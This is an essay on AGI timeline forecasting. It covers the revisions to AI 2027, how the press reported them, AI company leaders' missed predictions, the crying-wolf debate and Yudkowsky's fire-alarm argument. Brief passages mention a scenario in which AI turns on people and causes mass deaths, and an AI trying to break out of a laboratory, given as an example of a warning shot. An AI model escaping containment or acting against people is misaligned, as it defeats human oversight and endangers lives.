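Several things pushed the dates later during 2025. The team found mistakes in its timelines model. In a METR trial, experienced programmers took longer when allowed to use AI tools, which suggested AI was speeding up research less than the team had assumed. In November Kokotajlo wrote that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and Lifland moved his AGI median to 2035 after seeing early results from a new model.

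In April 2026 the dates reversed direction and moved earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR had revised its tests and that the newest models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the doubling time stays at four months, that last change alone makes the date about six months earlier, which is a good part of the revision.

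In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced a method based on "uplift", which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

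The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. A METR study put it between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this range was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Staff at Anthropic had estimated their own uplift at about 4. If the true figure is 1.2 and Kokotajlo's other estimates stay the same, the date moves to May 2029.

Kokotajlo's final median was earlier than May 2028 partly because, in the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the coding. He was also encouraged that methods using uplift, company revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date. But he had supplied the main estimates for all three himself, and anchoring could produce such agreement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits in a footnote that its authors may have unconsciously chosen estimates that confirmed their existing views,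 although they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

The authors described their August dates as only slightly earlier, but Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved by more than half a year, a large share of the time left. The uncertainty remained wide. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, while Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070.

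### The January headlines

The press paid most attention to the move to later dates. In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project released its new model, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* began by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a leading "doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of humanity's end. Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) went further, claiming that he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034. In the AI 2027 scenario, nobody has built superintelligence by April 2027, and the mass deaths come in 2030.

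The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) listed errors in the press coverage. Reporters had compared the old mode with a new date that was closer to a median. They had attributed the new date to Kokotajlo, although it came from the model's website, which then displayed results based on Lifland's estimates. Some accounts also compared a 2027 date for automated coding with a 2034 date for superintelligence, which is a much higher bar.

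Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. A reader who saw only "2027" and "2034" would have thought the delay was seven years. Even if the forecaster in the earlier example had kept the same probabilities, a reporter who compared her mode with her median would have announced a two-year delay.

The authors were partly to blame. They acknowledged that they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently. The website said whose estimates it was using in an explanatory note that was easy to miss, and the authors later changed the default to Kokotajlo's. Some coverage was more careful. According to tportal's version of the Guardian story, the authors had stressed from the start that 2027 was only the most likely date.

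Corrections spread slowly. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team said it had written to all the publications concerned. One replied, and it denied making a mistake. A reader suggested writing directly to the reporters and their editors, since the team had used general contact addresses. Nine months later, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still presented the January change as current and described it as moving Kokotajlo's median from 2027 to 2034. By then Kokotajlo had moved his dates earlier twice. One article on a small news site doesn't show how common the error was, but anyone who read it that month would have been misinformed about the size and direction of the latest change.

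### How the authors graded themselves

The authors had promised to check the scenario against events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) did this by estimating a pace for each measurable prediction. If the scenario has a quantity doubling in six months and the doubling takes nine, the pace is six divided by nine, or 67%.

OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, ahead of the $18 billion that AI 2027 predicted. Its valuation was behind, reaching $500 billion in October 2025, while the fictional company reached that level in June. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, were further behind. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

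Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, so a simple average would have given that subject almost half the weight. The authors instead averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%, summarised as about 65%. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. To their credit, they chose the method that gave the lower figures and published the alternative too.

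In August they put the pace at 70% to 90%, which overlaps with the range that different ways of averaging had already produced in February. They had also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench had been a clear miss. The apparently large improvement between the two grades is therefore poor evidence that progress sped up during 2026.

A low score can also mean that the authors were wrong about the starting point. Their prediction of how much AI would speed up research scored only 17%, according to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts. The AI Futures Project explained that it had published the scenario before seeing METR's trial, and so had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. By the end of the year, the speed-up was about what the team had assumed for the beginning.

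The authors convert a pace into a date by stretching the story's calendar. An event 21 months into the story would take 28 months at 75% of the story's pace and 35 months at 60%. Kokotajlo calculated that a pace of 75% would bring an automated coder in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% in early 2028. This method works only if the rest of the story slows by the same proportion. The authors said their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026, where they had mostly extended existing trends, than afterwards, when AI starts to speed up its own development. Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 are therefore evidence about the trends, but very little evidence about whether the later intelligence explosion will happen or whether the resulting AI will turn on people.

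AI 2027's predictions about people and governments have been less accurate than its predictions about technology. In "China Wakes Up", a section set in mid-2026, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI work, but the authors had seen no sign of this by August. Their largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. They wondered whether they had chosen a bad survey to measure this, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year before. One reader trusted the survey over the authors' impressions, because people who work on AI mostly meet others who are interested in it. A member of the team agreed that outsiders with no other information should do the same.

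### Fiction, a faulty graph and the title

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called AI 2027 a work of fiction and dismissed some of its conclusions as science-fiction nonsense. It is fiction in form, as its authors would hardly deny, but what matters is whether the forecasts behind the story are any good. When the authors moved their dates further out in November 2025, Marcus claimed vindication and complained that the United States had built national policy around a flawed timeline, according to the Marketing AI Institute. He offered no evidence there that the scenario had shaped policy. He also predicted that doomsday would not come by 2027, but the authors thought so too.

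The writer titotal, who analysed the error in the LEAP survey, criticised the timelines model on more technical grounds, especially its assumption that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

Small changes in that assumption can change the forecast a lot. Suppose AI can do 15-minute tasks today and the next doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, AI will manage 16-hour tasks in two years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it will manage tasks of about two and a half working weeks by then, and if each takes 15% less, tasks of more than two working years. In the 15% case, the horizon becomes infinite after about 27 months. The data available in early 2025 could not reliably separate these cases, so the choice between them rested largely on argument.

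In their response, the authors dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. They also accepted that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. By METR's measurements, progress in 2025 was 1.04 times as fast as on a correct central path, but 0.66 times as fast as on the path in the faulty graph. Readers who had relied on the graph could therefore reasonably conclude that AI was well behind schedule, while the authors could say it was on time.

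Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the title. He thought it traded credibility in 2027 for short-term attention, and that this hurt others who were trying to warn people more carefully. He had not complained before publication because he expected complaining to have no effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team had asked for his advice early on and would probably have changed the title if he had objected, and Yudkowsky accepted that his silence may have been a mistake. Kokotajlo now thinks an alternative title they considered, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, would have been better.

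Others defended putting a year in the title. One argued that people who believe AGI is close should say so loudly, so that others can act in time and can correct them if it doesn't happen. Another doubted that a less specific title would have drawn as much attention. AI 2027 makes a similar case for concrete predictions in its introduction, on the grounds that "sticking our necks out" would let people evaluate later who had been right.

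This is a good defence of the dated events inside the story, but it works less well for the title. The authors could check their revenue and benchmark predictions within months without putting a year on the cover. The title's year is also a poor test of their beliefs, because they expected it would probably be wrong. If 2027 passes without AGI, people who know only the title will think the forecast has failed, though anyone who has read the medians will have learned much less from it.

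### Updating in public

Before *AI 2027*, Lifland's recorded median moved earlier with every revision, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031. Five revisions in the same direction suggest that he may have been updating too slowly. His own account gives this some support, since he says that in 2021 he was discounting early dates because people who work on AI are biased towards them. He also attributes his move to 2035 partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. He may have heard better arguments from them or simply adopted their number. Since publication, both he and Kokotajlo have moved their dates later and then earlier again, as one would expect of people who respond to new evidence.

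Regular updates also let outsiders check the reasoning. Anyone can see that Kokotajlo lowered the requirement for an automated coder in April, and can undo that change if it seems unjustified. The updates also show that Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree despite using the same model and data. In August, their medians for the automated coder were still more than two years apart. When a reader pointed out that their AGI dates were not converging either, one of the authors admitted finding this increasingly worrying.

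But the updates are hard for a casual reader to follow. The team first forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, then switched to the automated coder, a slightly easier milestone. In August it announced that its forecasts would now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without delays such as government intervention. It had implied in earlier documents that it was allowing for such delays, though it had not thought much about them. The new assumption makes the forecasts more useful for deciding whether to slow AI down, but harder to score. If a date passes after a government or company has held development back, the team can fairly say that its assumption did not hold.

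There is little direct evidence of how the revisions have affected public trust. Measuring this would require asking readers how much they trusted the authors before and after a revision, and comparing those who read the authors' explanation with those who saw only a headline. The January coverage suggests that many more people saw only a headline. Some of them may now think of Kokotajlo as someone who wrongly predicted the end of the world, and others may respect him for changing his mind. The response on the team's own blog has been friendly, but people who read quarterly updates to a forecasting model were probably never the readers most likely to lose trust in the team.

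## Company leaders' dates and the charge of crying wolf

Unlike the AI Futures Project, the heads of AI companies have products to sell. They also have customers, investors and the attention of governments. Some of the dates they gave have passed without the predictions coming true. Critics cite these misses, and older ones, as a reason to discount warnings about AI in general.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

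In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, replied on 6 March that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It used "powerful AI" to mean systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer in every way a remote worker can, work alone on a task for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots.

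Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have repeated much the same forecast with very different degrees of confidence. In the introduction to its submission, the company simply told officials that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", meaning before January 2029. In a web post about the submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and credited this to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, Amodei wrote in that essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take "much longer". The Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, also from March 2025, records a more useful version. Amodei expected Nobel-level models in two to four years, with "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence", and added that if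 progress stalled, people might spend the next ten years laughing at him.

Most of these statements could come from one set of beliefs. Someone who gives powerful AI a 25% chance of arriving by early 2027 and a 75% chance by early 2029 can truthfully say that it could arrive as soon as late 2026. She can also say she is 75% confident of seeing it within four years. But she can't truthfully say she expects it by early 2027, because she thinks it will probably come later. If Amodei's beliefs were anything like hers, the web post overstated them.

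The web post also had the easiest sentence to quote. The AI policy newsletter Transformer gave the "we expect" version in its issue *What AI companies want from Trump*.

The deadline has not passed yet. AI has come closest to the definition in mathematics, but people could argue for a long time over whether a system matches a Nobel laureate in "most disciplines". The early date, however, has moved. In January 2026 Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further out, and presented this as what he had said in the 2024 essay. Counted from October 2024, one to two years meant late 2025 to late 2026, but counted from January 2026 it means 2027 to early 2028. This isn't a failed forecast, because he was only describing how soon powerful AI might come, but a reader who checks only the number of years will not notice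 that the dates have moved by more than a year.

### Ninety percent of the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei also made a forecast that people could check within months. He thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months" and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve.

Six months later, in September 2025, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI was generating about 40% of all code. Amodei disagreed, telling Salesforce head Marc Benioff in an interview that the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. He then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly.

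About seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined this claim. Its author, who works on AI safety and had spoken to Anthropic employees, estimated that AI wrote about half of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. A few teams were near 90%, and the whole company might have been too if single-use scripts were counted. He thought the forecast was probably false even for Anthropic alone, and more clearly false for the software industry. He was more troubled by Amodei's failure to admit the miss plainly than by the miss itself.

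In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, revisited Amodei's forecast a year after he made it. Its writer had expected to laugh at the forecast, but he now thought AI might well have generated at least 90% of the lines of code written that day, although he found Amodei's original remark too facile. If these reports are right, what Amodei expected in three to six months took ten to twelve.

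Having AI write 90% of the code would also speed up engineers less than the figure may suggest. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of her time writing code, and AI takes over nine-tenths of that work without using any of her time. She saves 36% of her hours and works about 1.6 times as fast, not ten times. Redwood Research guessed that the real gain would be less than twofold, though one reader expected at least fourfold. Amodei himself had said that people would still have to decide what the software should do and whether its design was secure.

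### How late the leaders were

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and make a real difference to what companies produce. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

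AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, marks both as missed, along with Amodei's forecast about code.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any human | Late 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman: agents join the workforce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed, though he said only that they might |
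| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Missed, perhaps true by early 2026 |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due |

By September 2026 the website had settled five forecasts and counted one as a success, Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful ones.

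Todd is much kinder to the company leaders and found them "only a little" too optimistic. He thinks someone would have done pretty well by expecting whatever the leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to eighteen. If a forecast comes true in twelve months instead of six, the Ledger scores it as a miss, while Todd considers it fairly good.

Todd's correction allows for a wait up to three times as long as forecast, which adds at most a year to a six-month forecast. In March 2025, Anthropic's forecast was for about 22 months ahead. If the same factor applied, powerful AI would arrive between January 2027 and September 2030. Nobody knows whether the factor applies to longer forecasts, but officials deciding what to do before 2029 would have wanted to know that the range might extend past the end of the administration.

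The leaders have done worse at predicting AI's effect on jobs. Tom's Guide's *Even the people building AI don't know exactly where it's going* relays a Reuters report that Altman now thinks he may have overestimated how quickly AI would eliminate entry-level office work. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, made the best-known mistake of this kind. He said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

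Hinton now calls this forecast "way early" and gives two reasons for the error. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked dealing with people and spent his days interpreting images. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys may have made a similar mistake when they pictured "every task".

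### What they know and what they want

Company leaders see new models months before anyone else does. Amodei also has a forecasting record that few can match. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that when training a model cost $1,000 to $10,000, he and his colleagues had measured how models improve with more computation and data, and had forecast that the trend would continue up to billions of dollars. In a later interview with Patel, a podcaster, he said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he would not have predicted the specific direction of code. This is his own assessment, but the growth of the industry broadly supports it. An error of a year or two is small in a ten-year forecast, but it is as long as the forecast itself when someone says that powerful AI may be one to two years away.

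Company leaders also have reasons to name early dates. The Decoder pointed out that *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared while Anthropic was looking for new investors. In its submission to the White House, Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and for AI tools across the federal government. Both requests are easier to justify if powerful AI is close. But Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test models for national security dangers too, which could make the company's own work harder. Redwood Research noted that Anthropic gains from exaggerating progress and from claiming that its predictions came true, yet the company's plan for reducing AI risks depends partly on people trusting what it says.

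Sincere people can also give biased dates. AI Impacts suspected that optimists are overrepresented among AI researchers, and this bias should be stronger among people who found a company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI risk at Cambridge, made a similar point to Fortune (2025) about the companies' staff.

Suppose a leader with strong private evidence that AGI is near would announce an early date 90% of the time, and a leader without it would do so 60% of the time because it helps to raise money. Hearing such an announcement should then multiply a listener's odds that the leader has this evidence by 1.5, for example raising the probability from 20% to 27%. The listener would learn far more from seeing the evidence.

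### Dates in government, and the backlash of August 2025

In May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in a speech about the EU budget that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. A group of scientists later asked her to retract the statement. 2026 was also the earliest year in Amodei's essay, though he offered it only as a possibility. The match doesn't prove she took the date from him. Her use of "expect" matters in a budget speech because officials plan spending around what they expect and treat possibilities as contingencies.

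Opinion in Washington moved the other way that summer. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and many people found it a smaller advance than they had hoped. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, said publicly that the warnings of imminent AGI had been wrong.

The dates in almost all of those warnings were still in the future. Anthropic's date was more than a year away, and the year in the title of *AI 2027* was further off. Hinton had said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might come in 5 to 20 years, which means 2028 at the earliest. Sacks and Krishnan could fairly say that GPT-5 was evidence against very fast progress, but one disappointing release could not prove anything about 2027.

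Their judgement looks worse after the progress of 2026. By September AI had made advances in mathematics that surprised almost every forecaster, and in October OpenAI claimed to have solved hundreds of open problems. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Commercial growth also exceeded the aggressive forecast in *AI 2027*, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by then.

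Sacks and Krishnan were wrong to treat the question as closed, though the early AGI dates may still be wrong. AGI had not arrived when they spoke, and faster progress on mathematics may not bring it by early 2027.

### The crying-wolf argument

Some of the people most concerned about AI brought up the risk of false alarms before their critics did. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction, and political leaders began to respond. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum then discussed whether this success had come too soon.

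The argument was roughly that if dangerous AI is more than ten years away, the politicians who warned about it in 2023 will look foolish by 2028, because the public will have seen useful products and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe. The danger may only just be beginning then, and support will be harder to win than if nobody had spoken. The proposed remedy was to say openly that dangerous systems might be well over a decade away, while explaining why some decisions could not wait.

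The most common reply was that AI would keep improving visibly, so nobody would look back on 2023 and think the alarm had been unfounded. The prediction about AI's progress has held up very well. But one participant doubted that impressive AI would make people more worried. If people benefit from it every day and nothing terrible happens, they may conclude that those who warned them were wrong about the danger, even if the warnings were right about the technology.

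By late 2024 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, was saying that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because companies kept releasing new systems and no catastrophe followed. The advocates' defenders answer that critics rarely cite a prediction that failed. The 2023 extinction statement gave no date, for example, and neither did the open letter that year asking laboratories to pause for six months. Critics often treat a proposal to regulate models above a certain size as a prediction that those models would be catastrophic, but people can support a precaution without expecting the disaster it is meant to prevent.

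Defenders also argue that people don't always think a new technology will end the world. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead electric wires, which had killed several people. But these were fears of local harm. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, arguing that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly told the public that he was mistaken, whereas many leading AI researchers are themselves giving the warning about AI.

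The Y2K bug is a harder case because a warning that leads to successful repairs looks like a false alarm from the outside. Experts warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, when programs that stored years as two digits would misread the date. Programmers spent years fixing the fault, and very little went wrong. Many people remember the episode as a panic.

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resources by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a better example for the sceptics. The researchers were experts who warned of a worldwide collapse, and many people now regard them as discredited. They expected growth to reach its limits within the next hundred years, so that date has not passed either. The history therefore supports a narrower reply than defenders usually give. Expert warnings of global catastrophe are uncommon, which is a reason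 to take the ones about AI seriously, but their rarity is little help in judging when the danger will come, and the public may lose patience long before the stated date.

Political opinion did turn, at least for a while. Amodei believes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He argues that this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 and 2026 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions even though the danger was closer. This fits the crying-wolf argument, except that he blames tone and weak evidence and does not mention missed dates. He also runs a company that competes for the same officials' attention and has an interest in presenting himself as the sober alternative. His account gives no way to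 separate the effect of the warnings from that of a new administration with its own views on regulation.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus makes almost the opposite complaint, that people who warned of imminent AGI did harm because officials believed them. He says the warnings gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that their models were critical to the nation's survival. Anthropic's submission offers some support for this, since the company used its early date to argue that the government should treat powerful AI as "a critical national asset". If Marcus is right, the main danger of an early date comes before it passes, while people are still acting on it. He doesn't show how much the warnings contributed, though, and governments also had ordinary commercial and military reasons to want the technology.

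### What a missed date should cost

How much a missed date should reduce trust in a warner depends on how confident the warner was. Suppose a sceptic gives a 2% probability that AGI will arrive by the end of 2027, and the year passes without it. The sceptic gave that outcome a 98% chance. A warner who said 20% gave it 80%, so the evidence against her is the ratio 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. A warner who said 90% gave it only 10%, so the ratio is 0.10/0.98, or about 0.10, and a lower ratio is stronger evidence against the warner.

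The last column of the table assumes that the listener initially thought the warner and the sceptic were equally likely to be right about AI.

| Warner's probability | Likelihood ratio after a miss | Listener's belief in the warner's picture |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 45% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 34% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 9% |

The first warner has lost very little, while the odds on the third have fallen about tenfold. If AGI had arrived, the 20% warner would have gained tenfold on the sceptic. That one success would leave her slightly ahead even with eleven misses on separate dates at the same odds. But misses add up, and five in a row would cut the odds on her picture to about 36% of what they were, so a listener who still trusted her as much as before would also be making a mistake.

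To score Amodei's forecast about code, which came without a probability, Redwood Research read "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance within six months. That left 35% for the actual outcome, that it didn't happen in that time. The author thought his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, where one bit is a factor of two. By that measure, the miss that earned an F should only have roughly halved the odds on Amodei's picture of AI progress relative to the author's.

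Warnings of a 20% chance of disaster will be false alarms four times out of five, even if the forecaster's judgement is perfect. They can still be worth acting on. If preparing would cost a town $1 million and being hit unprepared would cost it $50 million, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 2%, assuming the preparation works. If the town listened only to forecasters who were usually right, it would ignore most of the warnings it should act on.

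The calculation also applies only to the date. Someone may think that AGI is 20% likely by 2027 and that it would be very dangerous whenever it came. If 2027 passes without AGI, that is slight evidence against her view of the timing but almost none against her view of the danger, because nobody has yet built the system she fears.

Audiences have reasons to punish someone who warned of a 20% chance as well as someone who warned of a 90% chance. Many people never hear the percentage. Anthropic said "could" to the White House and "we expect" to its own readers, and reporters treated the most likely year in *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. Even people who do hear the number can't tell from one quiet year whether 20% was a good estimate, because a quiet year was the most likely outcome under both that estimate and a much lower one. Judging the estimate takes many forecasts, and few people will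 follow one person's forecasts for long enough.

People also judge advocates as a group. If twenty advocates give twenty different dates, one will soon prove wrong, and an opponent need only quote that one. Opponents can also use failed predictions that weren't warnings. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), a conservative opinion column, uses Hinton's mistake about radiologists to argue against heavy regulation of AI, though he was predicting that AI would be good at a useful job. The column also exaggerates his claim that AI would read scans better than radiologists into a prediction that radiology would end as a profession.

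Listeners can sometimes be right to ignore a hedge, because a company leader who says that AGI "could" come next year can repeat it every year without being wrong. A percentage is easier to hold someone to, because over many forecasts, events given a 20% chance should happen about one time in five. Amodei gave a percentage for his two-to-four-year forecast, which people can start scoring in 2029.

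## Warnings that name no date: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found, warns that AI much smarter than people would almost certainly kill everyone if companies built it with anything like today's methods. It declines to say in what year that might happen, which avoids the problem of missed dates. Yudkowsky gave the main reason for not naming a year in a 2017 essay about fire alarms, published five years before ChatGPT.

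### What a fire alarm does

Some researchers thought that AGI was too far away for useful work on its safety, and that such work could start once AGI was clearly getting close. Yudkowsky replied in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that it would never be clear. He pointed out that a fire alarm is rather poor evidence of a fire, much weaker than smoke coming from under a door. He could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a fire. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

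He based this on an experiment by Latané and Darley (1968), who let smoke into a small room through a vent while students filled out a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors who ignored it, 10% did. When the room held three real participants, somebody reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups, even though it grew thick enough to make people cough. If all three had behaved as they would have alone, at least one would have reported it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³).

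Yudkowsky's explanation is that each person hides their worry, sees the others looking calm, and concludes that the others are not worried. He thinks people do the same with AGI and mistake the fear of looking foolish for uncertainty about the date. To check for this, he suggests imagining that you give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, that everyone else agrees, and that everyone thinks a certain policy is the proper response. If you would then support the policy without hesitation, in his view your doubts were not about the date.

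People in the experiment were less likely to act when they had company, but embarrassment is only one possible reason. The students may have taken the others' calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless, which is the statistical herding that Ottaviani and Sørensen described. Or each may have left it to someone else to act. Darley and Latané ran another experiment in which participants heard a person apparently having a seizure and could not see whether anyone else was reacting. Among those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went to help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. The others' calm could not have misled the second group, so those who didn't help were probably leaving it to someone else. An alarm doesn't solve that problem, because five people can all know that a building is on fire and each assume that someone else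 has called the fire brigade.

The podcast Skeptoid describes a newer study that seems to contradict the older ones. Researchers watched video footage of real conflicts in public places and found that at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were present. Both results can be true, because if each of ten bystanders has only a 30% chance of stepping in, somebody will do so 97% of the time. A fight is also much easier to recognise than smoke from a vent. The signs of AGI are ambiguous, so the smoke is the better comparison, though the smoke experiment tested eight groups of students for a few minutes, which is very different from a dispute that has occupied experts for decades.

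### Inventions that seemed far away

The essay's other main evidence is historical. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

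Yudkowsky argues that experts say much the same thing whether an invention is near or distant, because "fifty years" usually means only that the speaker can't see how to do it. He does not claim that an invention is near whenever experts call it distant. If scientists call an invention distant 90% of the time when it really is, and 80% of the time when it is less than five years away, then hearing them say so should lower the odds of a near date by only about a tenth.

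The second percentage is the crucial one, and it can't be estimated from famous surprises. Estimating it would require a list of inventions chosen without regard to how the forecasts turned out. The list would have to include nuclear fusion, which, as MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* concedes, has been "twenty years away" for fifty years. The anecdotes are also a little unreliable. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website for MIRI's 2025 book, says Wright dejectedly predicted a thousand years, not fifty.

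Yudkowsky also argues that most people are badly placed to see AGI coming, because the date depends on what the best-informed researchers know, and everyone else judges by their own knowledge. Fermi was no longer sceptical three months before his reactor worked, but a physicist outside the project might still have thought it was decades away. Researchers also judge difficulty by the tools they have. When Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it took for the hardest feats in machine learning to become a week's work for one graduate, the most common answer was five years.

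At a conference where a panel mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing the panellists were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, which are sentences whose pronouns a reader can interpret only with common sense. AI was then getting 50% to 60% of them right, and the panellist was confident it would not reach 80% or 90%. Within months, a new method reached as much as 70%. The prediction still held when Yudkowsky wrote about it, but he was more interested in the silence, which suggested to him that the panellists had no model of progress to support their claim that AGI was decades away. But predicting what AI will do first is different from predicting when it will be able to do everything. Someone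 might reasonably be surer that AGI won't arrive within ten years than that AI won't manage a particular task within two.

One of Yudkowsky's readers showed that forecasters could lack warning even if they reasoned perfectly. If you roll a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, you should always expect to need twenty more rolls on average, even just before the roll that succeeds. Likewise, if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, a good forecaster will keep estimating an average wait of twenty years until it arrives. But she can still give useful probabilities without an alarm, such as a 23% chance that AGI arrives within five years and a 64% chance that it arrives within twenty.

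### Whether anything has served as an alarm

*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* defines an alarm as an achievement that people have agreed to treat as a sign that AGI is close. It distinguishes this from a "warning shot", an event that shows AI can be dangerous, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. People have proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as alarms. AI has now managed all of them, yet most people are still not persuaded that AGI is imminent.

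The events of 2025 fit Yudkowsky's prediction well. Two White House advisers dismissed warnings of imminent AGI only a month after AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

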